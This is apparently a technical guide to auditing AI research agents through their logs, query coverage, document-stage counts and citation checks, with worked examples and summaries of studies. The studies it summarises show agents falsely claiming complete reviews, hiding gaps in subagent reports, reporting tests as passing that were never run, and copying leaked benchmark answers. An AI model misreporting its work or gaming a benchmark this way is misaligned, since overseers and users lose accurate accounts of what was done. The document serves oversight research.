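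A hash chain can't show that the program logged every event. If a searcher runs a query through a tool that the program doesn't monitor, the query will be missing from the log, but the chain will still be intact. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. They suggest running the tool layer on secure hardware that can prove which code it is running, but they have not built this. A hash chain also can't show whether a record was true when it was logged. Bills and the search provider's logs can catch some of these problems because a different party wrote them.

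### What agents report about their own work

The sixth test is needed because a log mixes two kinds of evidence. The tool layer writes result lists and page fetches, while the model writes handoffs, gap lists and notes on archived passages. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) separates evidence in the agent's own text from evidence that tools return. A log can make the same distinction with one field that names the author of each record.

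There is little direct evidence on what agents claim to have searched. In a few runs with one OpenAI search model, Agent Ecosystem Testing found that the model often overstated the number of citations in its answer. Much larger studies exist for work on files and software.

Smyth and colleagues gave 12 models five tasks that involved reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit of a billing service. They counted a file as read if even one line found only in that file reached the agent or a subagent. The files fitted within every model's context window, yet in 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent left at least one file unread. In those incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review 52.8% of the time, didn't mention the gap 27.5% of the time, and admitted it 19.6% of the time.

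A second experiment with six of the models either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them made complete reviews more common. But when a review with subagents was incomplete, the final report hid the gap in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. A supervisor's statement that its searchers covered everything is therefore poor evidence that they did.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also did worse work. They missed 58.2% of the faults that the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read something from every file.

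These rates probably don't carry over directly to web research. The researchers designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. On average, the agent's final message referred to 9.4% of the actions in the log. Much of this omission is unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. More worryingly, the further the agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of its actions. If research agents do the same, a final report may describe the search that the supervisor intended, so the auditor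 should compare the report with the queries as well as the instructions.

An agent's stated reason for stopping also needs checking. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that handle patients' cases, agents clearly claimed in 717 final summaries that the work was complete. In 32% of those cases, the agent had not reached all the required outcomes.

*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) gives a procedure for checking a claim such as "confirmed by several sources". The auditor finds the tool call that would support the claim, checks that it returned relevant data and that the data supports the claim, and counts the sources the agent accessed, because one source doesn't count as cross-referencing.

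Using another model for these checks is risky. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge claims that simple matching couldn't settle, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model accepted 67% of the claims, while they accepted 36%. One claim they rejected was "All tests pass", from a session in which the agent had searched the test files but never run them.

### Recorded reasoning

The reasoning recorded in a searcher's log may be only a summary, though it is the only record that seems to explain why the searcher passed over a page. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's interfaces both return summaries, and that the summaries for Claude models are about a fifth as long as the hidden reasoning.

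Some providers supply a model's raw reasoning and others supply a summary, and this may also differ between models. A March 2026 survey in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral as providing raw reasoning. It also lists Anthropic's developer interface, with Claude Opus 4 as the example, which conflicts with the other paper. The log should therefore record whether each piece of reasoning is raw or summarised. There is often little reasoning to record. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any separate reasoning, and its median length was 40 characters.

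Even complete reasoning may omit the real cause of an action. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports that when models studied by Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) used hints to reach their answers, their reasoning mentioned the hints in fewer than 20% of cases. A searcher could similarly choose a page because it ranked first but write that it chose the page for its authority.

*Project Ariadne* (2026) tested the link between an agent's reasoning and its answer by changing the reasoning. In one case, the researchers had the agent start from the premise that humans don't cause climate change, and its final answer was almost identical to the original. They conclude that the reasoning justified an answer the model already had. But a model that recognised the premise as false and corrected it would also reach the same answer, so the example is weaker evidence than it looks.

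*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) advises researchers to test whether reasoning reflects a model's decision process before using it as evidence. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave raw reasoning out of their recorder because it varies between models, it raises privacy concerns, and providers' contracts may forbid customers to log it. Where the contract allows, raw reasoning is still worth keeping as a lead for a research audit. If a searcher wrote that it skipped the Larkfield filing because it looked out of date, the auditor can check the snippet in the result list. If the snippet had no date, it gave the searcher no basis for thinking the filing was out of date.

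## Auditing what was searched

Once the log has passed these tests, the auditor can use it to check whether the system searched for everything the user asked for, by comparing each requirement with the queries.

### From the request to the queries

The auditor starts by splitting the request into requirements, before reading any of the supervisor's instructions, because an auditor who relies on the supervisor's breakdown will miss whatever it left out. The requirements include restrictions, which an agent can easily drop, such as the condition "full-time" in the job search that Zhan and colleagues describe.

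For each requirement, the auditor checks whether any instruction covered it and whether any queries were related to it. The auditor also notes the language of those queries, the types of source they reached and the dates they covered. The auditor then marks the requirement as never searched, searched without result, or answered.

Suppose a user asks for the current directors of Larkfield and of its German subsidiary, anyone who has joined or left either board since May, and the Larkfield directors' seats on other boards. The table might look like this:

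| Requirement | Instruction | Query | Language, sources, dates | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's current directors | s3 | Larkfield board of directors | English; company website; any date | Answered |
| Changes to Larkfield's board | s4 | Larkfield director appointed filing | English; regulatory filings; since May | Answered |
| The subsidiary's current directors | s5 | Larkfield Germany board members | English; news sites; any date | Searched without result |
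| Changes to the subsidiary's board | none | none | none | Never searched |
| Ana Reyes's other board seats | s6 | Ana Reyes director | English; news sites; any date | Answered |
| The other directors' other board seats | s6 | none | none | Never searched |

Two requirements are marked "never searched", for different reasons. The supervisor's instructions never included changes to the subsidiary's board. They did include every director's other board seats, in s6, but the searcher looked up only Reyes. A developer would need to correct the supervisor's behaviour in the first case and the searcher's in the second.

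When a search finds nothing, how much the auditor can conclude depends on which queries the searcher tried. The subsidiary's directors probably appear in German records, but the searcher tried only one query, in English. The auditor can report that this query found nothing, but not that the names are unavailable. Before marking anything "never searched", the auditor should also check the pages the searcher opened for other reasons, since one of them may contain the answer.

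Filling in this table by hand is slow when a run contains a hundred queries. *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li et al., 2026) describes a program that does much of the matching. The program turns a trajectory into a graph that links each query to whatever prompted it, which can be a requirement in the question, evidence that an earlier query found, or an earlier search that failed. It links terms with no visible source to "prior knowledge", meaning that the model probably remembered or guessed them.

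Ordinary code extracts the queries and the obvious matches, and a language model works out the remaining links. Compared with 100 graphs that people had annotated, the program's links had an F1 score of 0.86. One of its measures is useful for any request whose requirements can be checked independently:

coverage = requirements targeted by queries that directly support the answer / all requirements

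In the Larkfield table, three of the six requirements have answers, so if the report uses all three, coverage is 0.5.

Sang and colleagues applied the program to 1,350 runs by five agents. They combined coverage, how the evidence reached the answer, and how much the agent relied on prior knowledge into one score. When they compared a correct run with an incorrect one by the same agent, the correct run had the better score about 85% of the time. The score predicted correctness better than a language model that read the raw trajectory or the list of queries.

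The exceptions show that a good score is not proof. Some wrong answers had well-organised support for the wrong target, and some right answers relied on prior knowledge that happened to be correct. The program also misses some links, which can make a searched requirement look unsearched. An auditor should therefore reread the queries before reporting an omission.

### Omissions the system knew about

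The table identifies what the searcher looked for, and the gap list identifies what the supervisor thought was missing. Comparing them separates three kinds of omission:

- Known. The requirement has no answer and is still on the gap list at the end. Its counter gives the number of attempts, subject to the ambiguity in how the supervisor counts them.
- Unknown. The requirement has no answer and was never on the list, so the supervisor probably overlooked it when it broke down the request.
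- Wrongly closed. The requirement was on the list, and the supervisor deleted it before the searcher had found a full answer.

If the subsidiary's directors remain on the gap list, the supervisor had recorded them as missing and could have told the user. Under Zhu's prompt, the final report should mention major gaps that remain. Users can then look elsewhere or order another search, but they get no warning about a gap that was never identified or was wrongly closed.

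The auditor needs every version of the gap list to find gaps that the supervisor closed wrongly. The final version looks the same whether the supervisor deleted a gap too early or never listed it.

### The Erik Solheim run

Zhu's published run on Erik Solheim, a former Norwegian environment minister and head of the UN Environment Programme, appears to contain a wrongly closed gap. The request was for his party history, education, complete career and family, and the search had three phases.

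In phase 1, the supervisor asked for basic details, party membership and the main career milestones, with priority for official Norwegian sources and Wikipedia. The searcher combined Solheim's name with any of the terms "biografi", "miljøminister" (environment minister), "SV" (the Socialist Left Party) and "født" (born). It targeted Norwegian Wikipedia and the websites of the government and parliament. The results outlined Solheim's career but left gaps for the names of Solheim's spouses, the early schools and a period in mid-career. According to Zhu's template for the request, wiki pages are unavailable, so an auditor would also want to know why the searcher could retrieve one.

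In phase 2, the supervisor asked about four things at once: Solheim's early education, the name of Solheim's spouse, Solheim's years at Norges Handikapforbund (a disability organisation) from 1985 to 1987, and positions after 2018. This departed from its prompt, which limits an instruction to one main task or two very closely related gaps. The searcher worked in Norwegian and English. It found the family details and the 1985 post on the Norwegian encyclopedia site snl.no, and the positions after 2018 on LinkedIn. According to Zhu's summary, only the early schools were then still missing.

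Phase 3 searched only for those schools, using Norwegian queries. One query combined Solheim's name with "skole" (school), "Bolteløkka", "Ila" or "Bislett", the part of Oslo where Solheim grew up. Another used Norwegian terms for upbringing, childhood and early life. A fact box in the newspaper VG listed the two missing schools, Bolteløkka and Ila, and the news site Nettavisen supported other details of the profile. This phase accounts for about half of the run's messages.

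Some of these queries contain names that the search had apparently not yet found. The searcher used the names of both spouses in a phase 2 query, although phase 1 had not identified them, and it used the names of both schools in phase 3. It may have seen the names on an earlier page, or the model may have remembered or guessed them. In the graph that Sang and colleagues propose, any name without an earlier source would get a link from prior knowledge. Using the names early did no harm here, because the searcher later found sources for them.

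Zhu then compared the finished biography, which the system wrote with Grok, with a reference list of 36 entries pooled from the findings of several runs. Grouping the entries by type gives this result:

| Type of entry | Full match | Partial match | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Party history | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Career posts that began before November 2018 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Career posts that began in or after November 2018 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
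| Relatives | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 23 | 5 | 8 |

The five missing later posts are a seat on the climate council of the Indian politician MK Stalin, an ambassadorship for the Global Solar Council, an advisory post at the Global Wind Energy Council, a seat on the board of the International Hydropower Association, and chief executive of the Plastic REVolution Foundation. The other missing entries are military service in the 1970s, a party committee seat from 1985 to 1987, and a second period as an adviser at the foreign ministry from March 2012 to January 2013.

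A reader of the biography would have had little reason to suspect any of this. The judge model marked 32 of the 33 entries as fully supported and one as partly supported.

### What the Solheim log suggests

The supervisor's requests covered the years after 2018 and the searcher found several positions, so the auditor cannot mark those years "never searched". Judging from the log, the supervisor appears to have treated a partial list as complete. Finding one school answers "Which school came before Oslo Cathedral School?", but a request for "positions after 2018" has no clear end point, so a handoff with four or five positions can look like a full answer. The run probably did not stop for lack of budget, because its messages are numbered only up to 40, well short of the cap of 100 model calls.

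Looking for empty periods in the career would have caught only one of the eight omissions, the adviser's post of 2012, because without it the biography had nothing for the months between the ministry and the next job. The other seven fall in years for which the biography already had a job or a course of study. Under Zhu's research plan, the system should look for gaps in phase 3, especially between the ages of 18 and 65. Solheim was 57 in 2012, but the system spent phase 3 researching Solheim's primary and lower secondary schooling.

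The request included the schools, so the supervisor had a reason to look for them. But a breakdown by type of position might have served the user better. If the gap list had separate lines for paid jobs, board seats and advisory posts after 2018, a handoff with no board seats would have left the board seat line empty.

The published log is too condensed to show where the five posts were lost. LinkedIn may have listed them and the searcher failed to archive them, they may have appeared in a result list that the searcher passed over, or they may have reached the archive and been left out when the coder wrote the biography. The published account includes neither the full result lists nor the successive versions of the gap list, so even the conclusion that the gap was wrongly closed is an inference from Zhu's summary.

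Zhu's data release could narrow this down because it includes the web pages that the systems retrieved and the archived passages, though it lists no message-level logs. If a page from this run mentions the Global Solar Council post, the searcher opened the page and the post was lost later. If no page mentions it, the post was lost earlier, but the auditor still can't tell whether the search engine failed to return the right page or the searcher ignored it.

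The count of eight is also uncertain. The biography includes the presidency of the Europe-Asia Center and a role at the Global Renewables Alliance. Both are marked as fully supported, but neither is on the reference list, so the list may have other omissions. The judge also gave a partial match to Solheim's post as chairman of the Green Hydrogen Organization, although none of the 33 entries mentions that organisation.

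### Why a plan is no record of action

An agent can write a plan and then do something else. An auditor who had only the research plan for Solheim would have expected phase 3 to check the adult career. Auditors may be tempted to rely on plans because they are short and tidy, and because some systems show them to users.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Three models wrote plans and then carried them out in an ordinary ReAct loop, with the plan in the context. A program counted a plan as kept only if the agent carried out every step the program could check, in the stated order, though the agent could take extra actions between steps. The four benchmarks covered simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), website navigation (Mind2Web and WebArena) and software repair (SWE-bench Verified).

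On ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, agents kept the plan in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. The paper's abstract gives a range of 22% to 45%, which omits the 12% result for Gemma on SWE-bench. On WebArena, the rate was 42% to 68%.

Agents kept longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they kept 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of those with more than seven. A thorough research plan can easily have more than seven steps.

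None of these tasks is web research, and two of the models have 35 billion parameters or fewer, so the rates may not apply to a strong supervisor. The measurement is also rough. On 100 ALFWorld runs, the program's agreement with two human annotators was 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.35, which suggests that people also find it hard to decide whether an agent followed a plan.

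A supervisor and searcher system has some protection, because the program delivers each instruction to a searcher. Oota and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which an orchestrator gave subtasks to workers and the program controlled the order, so the agents could not rearrange the plan. On ALFWorld, the agents still finished only 79% to 85% of the planned subtasks within their budget, and the whole plan in 30% to 41% of tasks. A record of an assignment is therefore good evidence that the supervisor assigned the task, but weak evidence that the searcher completed it.

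Departing from a plan is often sensible in research. If the first search shows that Larkfield has sold its German subsidiary, the supervisor should drop the remaining questions about the subsidiary's current board. The auditor should check the queries against the plan and look for the evidence that justified each change.

### Queries that match no requirement

The auditor should also check the table in the other direction for queries that serve no requirement. Most will be harmless, but some may show that an agent reached a correct answer in a way the user would not accept.

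Anthropic found cases of this kind when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, whose 1,266 questions have fixed answers. If someone posts the answers online, an agent with a search tool can find them without doing the research. In March 2026, Anthropic updated the model's *System Card* (2026) after an improved check for cheating flagged 11 "unintended solutions" in the multi-agent results. The company blocked the leaks and reran those questions. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

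Checking the final answers could not have revealed the problem, because a copied answer gets the same score as a researched one. The orchestrator in this system had no search tools and could only start subagents, so a log of the orchestrator alone would not have included the searches either.

The eight repeated successes show that a system that reaches an answer improperly may still be able to find it properly. The choice of remedy also affects the score, which would have fallen to 85.94% if Anthropic had marked all 11 answers wrong. For the best single-agent configuration, Anthropic marked the three newly flagged answers wrong without rerunning the questions.

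Checks of this kind can miss cases. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Anthropic blocked known sources of leaked answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every transcript, and people reviewed only those it flagged. A later version of the check found three more cases. An auditor who uses this method should also read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts.

### PRISMA-S as a model for reporting searches

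Medical librarians and researchers have long faced a similar problem. A systematic review tries to find every relevant study on a question, so readers need to know how the team searched. Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues (2021) developed *PRISMA-S*, a 16-item checklist for reporting these searches. They started with 405 possible items from 61 sources and narrowed them down through expert surveys, a conference and public comment.

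Under the checklist, reviewers should report every search strategy "copied and pasted exactly as run", with the database, the date, any limits and the number of records found. Its guidance on general search engines also suits AI agents. Reviewers should state whether they tried to reduce personalised results. If they read only the first 50 results, they should report that cut-off and explain why they chose it.

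Rethlefsen and colleagues want readers to be able to rerun a search and get nearly the same results for the same period. This is difficult even for people. They cite research that found only 64% of reviews co-authored by librarians included reproducible searches.

An AI agent's searches are harder to audit because the agent usually chooses each query after reading earlier results. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) analyses 14.44 million search requests from agents in 3.97 million sessions, about 3.6 per session, and tracks how agents reformulate their queries. An auditor can rerun the logged queries to check whether the search engine has changed, but this doesn't show whether the agent would search the same way again.

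The checklist therefore needs some additions:

| What PRISMA-S asks for | What to add for adaptive queries |
|---|---|
| Each search strategy exactly as run | Every query in order, with the instruction or result that prompted it |
| Limits and the reasons for them | Required terms, excluded terms and site restrictions that the searcher chose during the run |
| Date of the last search | Time of every query |
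| Number of records from each source | The saved result list for every query, including results the model did not see |
| How the team removed duplicates | Which queries returned the same page, so that the auditor counts it once |
| Any peer review of the search | A review of the prompts, tools and stopping rules before the run, and of the queries afterwards |

None of the 16 items covers the decision to stop searching, which matters much more when the agent can always write another query. The report should therefore include the log's record of that decision.

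*PRISMA-LLM* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) extends this kind of reporting to reviews that use language models. It proposes five levels of disclosure, from reviews that use ready-made software to those that use teams of agents. At the highest level, a review team would report the agents' roles, handoffs, shared state, stopping rules and audit logs, and how the agents resolved conflicts. The proposal draws on an analysis of 888 papers about automating reviews. Among those published since 2023, 38.0% of the papers about software products reported no evaluation, compared with 9.3% of the papers about language models.

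Zabaleta and Lin stress that a higher level requires more disclosure but does not imply more risk. A simple tool that excludes studies without human review can do more damage than a complicated team of agents that only helps with drafting. In a research system, therefore, even a single searcher needs a full account of its queries if nobody else will check what it left out.

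## Following documents from the result list to the citation

A searcher can run the right query and still fail to use the document it needed. So after checking the queries, the auditor follows individual documents through the log to find the last stage each one reached.

### Counting documents at each stage

The count starts with a list of documents that should have contributed to the report. Benchmarks supply such a list, but the auditor of a real report has to build one. The auditor then marks every stage that each document reached at any point in the run. Suppose five documents bear on the request about Larkfield:

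| Document | Exposed | Opened | Archived | Cited | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German register entry for the subsidiary | no | no | no | no | Instructions, queries and search tool |
| Filing on a director's resignation | yes | no | no | no | How the searcher chooses among results |
| Annual report listing other board seats | yes | yes | no | no | The text the page tool returned, then the searcher's reading of it |
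| Press release on a new chair | yes | yes | yes | no | The handoff, and the model that writes the report |
| Filing on Ana Reyes's appointment | yes | yes | yes | yes | Whether the sentence matches the passage |

The searcher saw four of the five documents, opened three and archived two, and the report cites one. Each loss needs its own repair.

The auditor also has to merge versions of the same document before counting. Li and Zhao do this by stripping version numbers from paper IDs.

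Counts of the documents seen and cited don't show whether the agents left out useful ones without a list of relevant documents to check against. If a searcher saw 150 results and the report cites 10, the other 140 may all have been useless. The attribution gap, which counts the logged pages that an answer doesn't cite, has the same weakness.

Documents and passages can also disappear inside the search tool. *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) followed passages through a tool that retrieves pages, filters and reranks them, and extracts text for the agent. The questions came from BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed document collection. Of the passages that supported an answer and reached the extraction step, 42.7% never got to the agent. If the log contained only what the agent saw, a developer might rewrite the queries when the extraction step was at fault.

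### One right paper per question

Li and Zhao call their method decision-checkpoint auditing. At each turn t, the program saves a checkpoint

cₜ = (sₜ, aₜ, oₜ, costₜ)

where s is the state of the search (the candidates, past queries, papers the agent has tried to open and excerpts it has kept), a is the action, o is what the tool returned, and cost covers tokens and time. The checkpoints contain no information about the right answer. After the run, code looks for the target paper's ID in the result lists and tool calls, so no judge model has to decide whether the agent saw or opened it. A judge model decides only whether the final answer names the right paper.

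They applied this to 540 questions from AutoResearchBench, each of which describes one scientific paper that the agent has to identify. The agent searched under five conditions:

- raw: it uses the whole question, word for word, as every query
- keyword: it writes short queries from distinctive terms and can revise them
- read-first: it writes keyword queries, and a rule makes it try to open a paper after each search
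- decomposition: it splits the question into parts and searches once for each
- adaptive: it assesses the candidates after each search and rewrites the query

| Condition | Correct | Wrong, target neither exposed nor opened | Wrong, target exposed but not opened | Wrong, target opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 96 (17.8%) | 333 | 67 | 44 |
| Keyword | 133 (24.6%) | 64 | 277 | 66 |
| Read-first | 133 (24.6%) | 62 | 273 | 71 |
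| Decomposition | 138 (25.6%) | 67 | 277 | 58 |
| Adaptive | 122 (22.6%) | 68 | 282 | 68 |

The read-first row adds up to 539 because one run crashed and left no trajectory.

Keyword queries brought the target into a result list on 476 questions, compared with 207 for raw queries. Most of this improvement did not lead to correct answers. Of the 333 questions on which the raw agent never saw or opened the target, the keyword agent answered 64 correctly. On 182 of the others, it saw the target but didn't open it, and answered incorrectly. It also got 49 questions wrong that the raw agent had got right, which is why accuracy rose by only 6.9 percentage points.

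The counts show that in this setting, better queries nearly solved the problem of getting the right paper into the agent's results, and that the agent now mostly fails to pick that paper from them. A developer who looked only at the accuracy would conclude that better queries help a little.

Long result lists explain part of this, since the agent could ask for up to 200 candidates. When the target first appeared below rank 50, the keyword agent never opened it in 79% of cases. Even when it first appeared in the top five, the agent never opened it in 47% of cases. The agent usually had time to go back, taking a median of 13 more actions after first seeing the target. Budget may still have mattered, because 167 of the 277 runs in which the agent saw the target but never opened it hit a token or turn limit.

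### Forcing the agent to read

The keyword agent answered correctly on 125 of the 191 questions where it opened the target, but on only 8 of the 285 where it saw the target and left it unopened. This difference may come more from choosing papers well than from reading them, because an agent tends to open papers that already look right. Forcing the agent to open more papers may therefore help less than these figures suggest.

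The read-first condition tests the idea. If the agent tries to search again or answer without having opened anything from its latest results, the program replaces that action with an attempt to open the highest-ranked paper the agent has not yet tried. An attempt to open any paper satisfies the rule, so the program does not intervene if the agent opens one unprompted.

The agent made 27.4% more reading calls than under the keyword condition, but it opened the target on only 199 questions, up from 191. The program forced 1,720 calls, and only 22 of them went to the target, because the highest-ranked unopened paper was usually not the target.

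Read-first gained 60 correct answers and lost 60 others, so accuracy stayed at 24.6%. Li and Zhao ran each condition once, so it isn't clear whether the rule helped on some questions and hurt on others, or whether two keyword runs would have differed just as much. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −4.1 to +4.1 points, so a small effect in either direction is possible. Still, the test gives no reason to expect much from extra reading unless the searcher also gets better at choosing what to read.

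Several features of the study limit how far its numbers carry over:

- The search engine covered 3.16 million titles and abstracts but only 7,703 full texts, and half of those were target papers from the wider benchmark. This probably made the targets easier to find than they would be on the open web.
- Every condition requested the same model name, gpt-5.6-luna, but the records don't establish which version answered or with what reasoning settings. Some of the differences between conditions could come from the model.
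- An attempt to open a paper counts as opening it. On every question where the agent tried to open the target, at least one attempt returned some matching text, but nobody checked whether the text was enough to answer the question.
- The researchers looked at 77 of the questions while designing the read-first rule. Without those, read-first has 52 gains and 50 losses.

### When several documents matter

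Most research requests need more than one document. In *INSPIRE*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2026) extended stage counting to these requests. They rewrote each of 476 computer-science papers as a research problem with the solution removed, then asked agents for up to ten earlier papers that would help solve it. The targets are works that the original paper cited and built on, graded by importance.

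The score, called nDCG, gives more credit for important papers and for placing them high on the list:

nDCG = (sum of gⱼ / log₂(j + 1) over the submitted list) / (the same sum for the best possible list)

Here gⱼ is the grade of the paper in position j, and a perfect list scores 1. The researchers calculate the score three times. Exposed gain is what the agent would have scored by choosing and ordering perfectly from everything it saw. Selected gain is what it would have scored by perfectly ordering the papers it submitted. The final score is what it actually got. Subtracting each from the one before gives the loss at each stage:

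| Model | Lost at exposure | Lost at selection | Lost at ranking | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.520 | 0.094 | 0.102 | 0.284 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.677 | 0.054 | 0.080 | 0.189 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.674 | 0.093 | 0.069 | 0.164 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.710 | 0.072 | 0.067 | 0.151 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.816 | 0.036 | 0.038 | 0.110 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B Base | 0.847 | 0.034 | 0.037 | 0.082 |

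The papers that Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol found were almost equally useful, but GPT-5.6-Sol discarded more of them. The Gemini 3.1 and Qwen models have small selection losses mainly because they found so few papers worth selecting.

Every model lost the most papers at exposure, whereas Li and Zhao's keyword agent lost the most after it. The tasks differ enough to explain this. An AutoResearchBench question describes the paper to be found, while an *INSPIRE* agent must work out what kind of paper would help. A useful paper that the original work never cited also scores nothing, so the exposure loss may be overstated. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a benchmark for finding papers that inspire new research, reports a similar pattern: about half of its target papers appeared in no search results. Selection also failed on one query, where the search tool ranked two target papers first and fifth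 but one of the agents left both out of its final ranking.

Ding and colleagues warn that these losses show where useful papers disappeared, but not why. A paper may be missing from every result list because the agent misjudged what was relevant, worded its queries badly or had a poor search engine.

In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave six agents the same search engine. Human annotators had labelled which documents are relevant to each of 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions and which are sufficient to derive the answer. The agents found between 52.0% and 78.7% of the answer documents, a difference that must come from their queries because the search engine was the same.

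The labels also let the researchers divide wrong answers into four groups that need different remedies:

| What the agent found | What to change |
|---|---|
| No relevant document | Give up the first hypothesis and search from another angle |
| Relevant documents, but none with the answer | Make the last queries more precise |
| Some of the answer documents | Search for the rest, and check how the agent combines them |
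| All of the answer documents | Improve verification and the way the agent extracts its answer |

Two agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different fixes. Kimi K2.6 scored 69.2% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 68.6%, but Kimi had found at least one answer document in most of its failures, while DeepSeek had found none in most of its failures. A document counts as found if it appeared in a result list, so Kimi may never have opened the documents it found in some of those failures.

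### From the searcher's notes to the citation

After the searcher has archived the right passage, the report can still misstate it or lose its citation. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced such faults in three open research systems on 20 tasks. When a report sentence lacks support from its citations, their method compares it with everything the writing agent received and looks for one of four faults:

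- Hallucination: nothing the agent received fully supports the sentence.
- Uncited input: the supporting text had no citation when it reached the agent.
- Uncited output: the agent received a cited source and left the citation out.
- Insufficient citations: the agent kept some of the necessary citations and dropped others.

If the writing agent made none of these mistakes, the method repeats the test on the agent that supplied its text, then on each earlier agent in turn, until it finds a mistake or reaches a source page.

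In AI-Q, a system from NVIDIA, 84.7% of the faults in final reports began with the supervisor. About 70% of the supervisor's faults concerned citations, and the rest were hallucinations. Yet the supervisor made mistakes in only 30.9% of the sentences the researchers sampled, compared with 70.8% for the agent that wrote research notes. The supervisor writes the report, so its mistakes reach the reader directly, while a mistake in the notes may be left out of the report. The method also stops at the first fault it finds when tracing back from the report, so a supervisor's error can hide an earlier one in the notes.

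The researchers then tried two fixes separately on 50 tasks. One was to tell the supervisor not to use uncited information, and the other was to replace the research notes with extracts from the cited pages. Each raised the share of claims supported by their citations from 64.5% to about 70%, with no clear change in report quality. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger. Extracts are a sensible choice in any case, because only 3.8% of AI-Q's extracts had lost context in a way that changed or obscured their meaning.

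An agent may also cite a page after seeing only its search snippet, but a simple rule can prevent this. *CITECHOICE* (2026), a study of how agents choose what to cite, instructs its answering model not to cite a snippet unless the program has extracted the page's content.

A page that the agent opened and cited may still not support the sentence that cites it. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and found that their links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but that factual accuracy was the weakest of its three measures. Accuracy fell as the models searched more, while the other two measures stayed stable, so counting cited documents would not have revealed the decline.

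### How DeepHalluBench checks a run

DeepHalluBench, a benchmark by Zhan and colleagues, checks the plans and intermediate summaries as well as the report. It splits the user's request into sub-queries with one condition each, the plans into single actions, and the summaries and report into single claims. In the Larkfield run, "changes since May" would be a sub-query, "search for regulatory filings" an action, and "Ana Reyes joined the board in November" a claim.

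The program first compares each claim in the report with the pages it cites. If they don't support it, the program searches everything else the system retrieved. If it finds support there, the claim is misattributed. For example, the report might cite Larkfield's website for the appointment when only the filing mentions it. If no retrieved page supports the claim, it counts as fabricated. Claims in intermediate summaries usually have no citations, so the program checks them against all retrieved pages. It also accepts those that follow reasonably from earlier supported claims.

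"Fabricated" here means unsupported by the recorded evidence, so a fabricated claim can still be true. The researchers had no structured logs for the commercial systems, so they rebuilt those runs from web pages. A sound claim could therefore count as fabricated if a page didn't show a source that the system had read.

The program also checks the planning for actions that deviate from the request and for propagation, the researchers' term for actions that build on an earlier fabricated claim. It counts a sub-query as neglected if no action addressed it.

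Measuring ignored evidence is harder, since a system can't use everything it retrieves. The program cuts the retrieved pages into chunks of 15 sentences, groups similar chunks into clusters and ranks the clusters by their relevance to the sub-queries. A cluster counts as used if at least one of its chunks supported a claim. Each ignored cluster receives a penalty:

penalty = chunks in the cluster × lower-ranked clusters that the system used / rank of the cluster

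Ignoring a cluster therefore costs more if it is large and highly relevant, and if the system used less relevant material instead. Here is an invented example with five clusters:

| Rank | Cluster | Chunks | Used | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Filing on Reyes's appointment | 1 | no | 1 × 2 / 1 = 2 |
| 2 | Larkfield's board page | 4 | yes | none |
| 3 | News about the board | 3 | no | 3 × 1 / 3 = 1 |
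| 4 | Directors' biographies | 2 | yes | none |
| 5 | Company history | 2 | no | 2 × 0 / 5 = 0 |

The total penalty is 3. To turn it into a score between 0 and 1, the program divides it by an approximate worst case, in which the system ignores the same number of clusters but they are the most relevant ones. With two clusters used and three ignored, the worst case is

2 × (1/1 + 4/2 + 3/3) = 8

and the score is 3/8, or 0.375.

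The formula has two odd consequences. If the search had returned three copies of the filing, its penalty would be 6 and the score would rise to 7/12, or 0.58, even though the system would have missed the same fact. If the system had used only the filing and ignored the other four clusters, the score would be 0, because no ignored cluster would have been more relevant than the filing. A low score means that the system followed the order of relevance, even if it left most of the evidence unused.

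### What DeepHalluBench found

Zhan and colleagues tested six systems. The ignored-evidence column gives the score from 0 to 1, and the other columns give percentages of claims, actions or sub-queries. Lower is better in every column.

| System | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Ignored evidence | Deviating actions | Neglected sub-queries | Propagated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
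| Gemini | 11.0 | 11.0 | 0.28 | 0.4 | 18.8 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | 14.6 | 7.5 | 0.31 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Perplexity | 9.8 | 12.2 | 0.39 | 3.1 | 18.4 | 0.2 |
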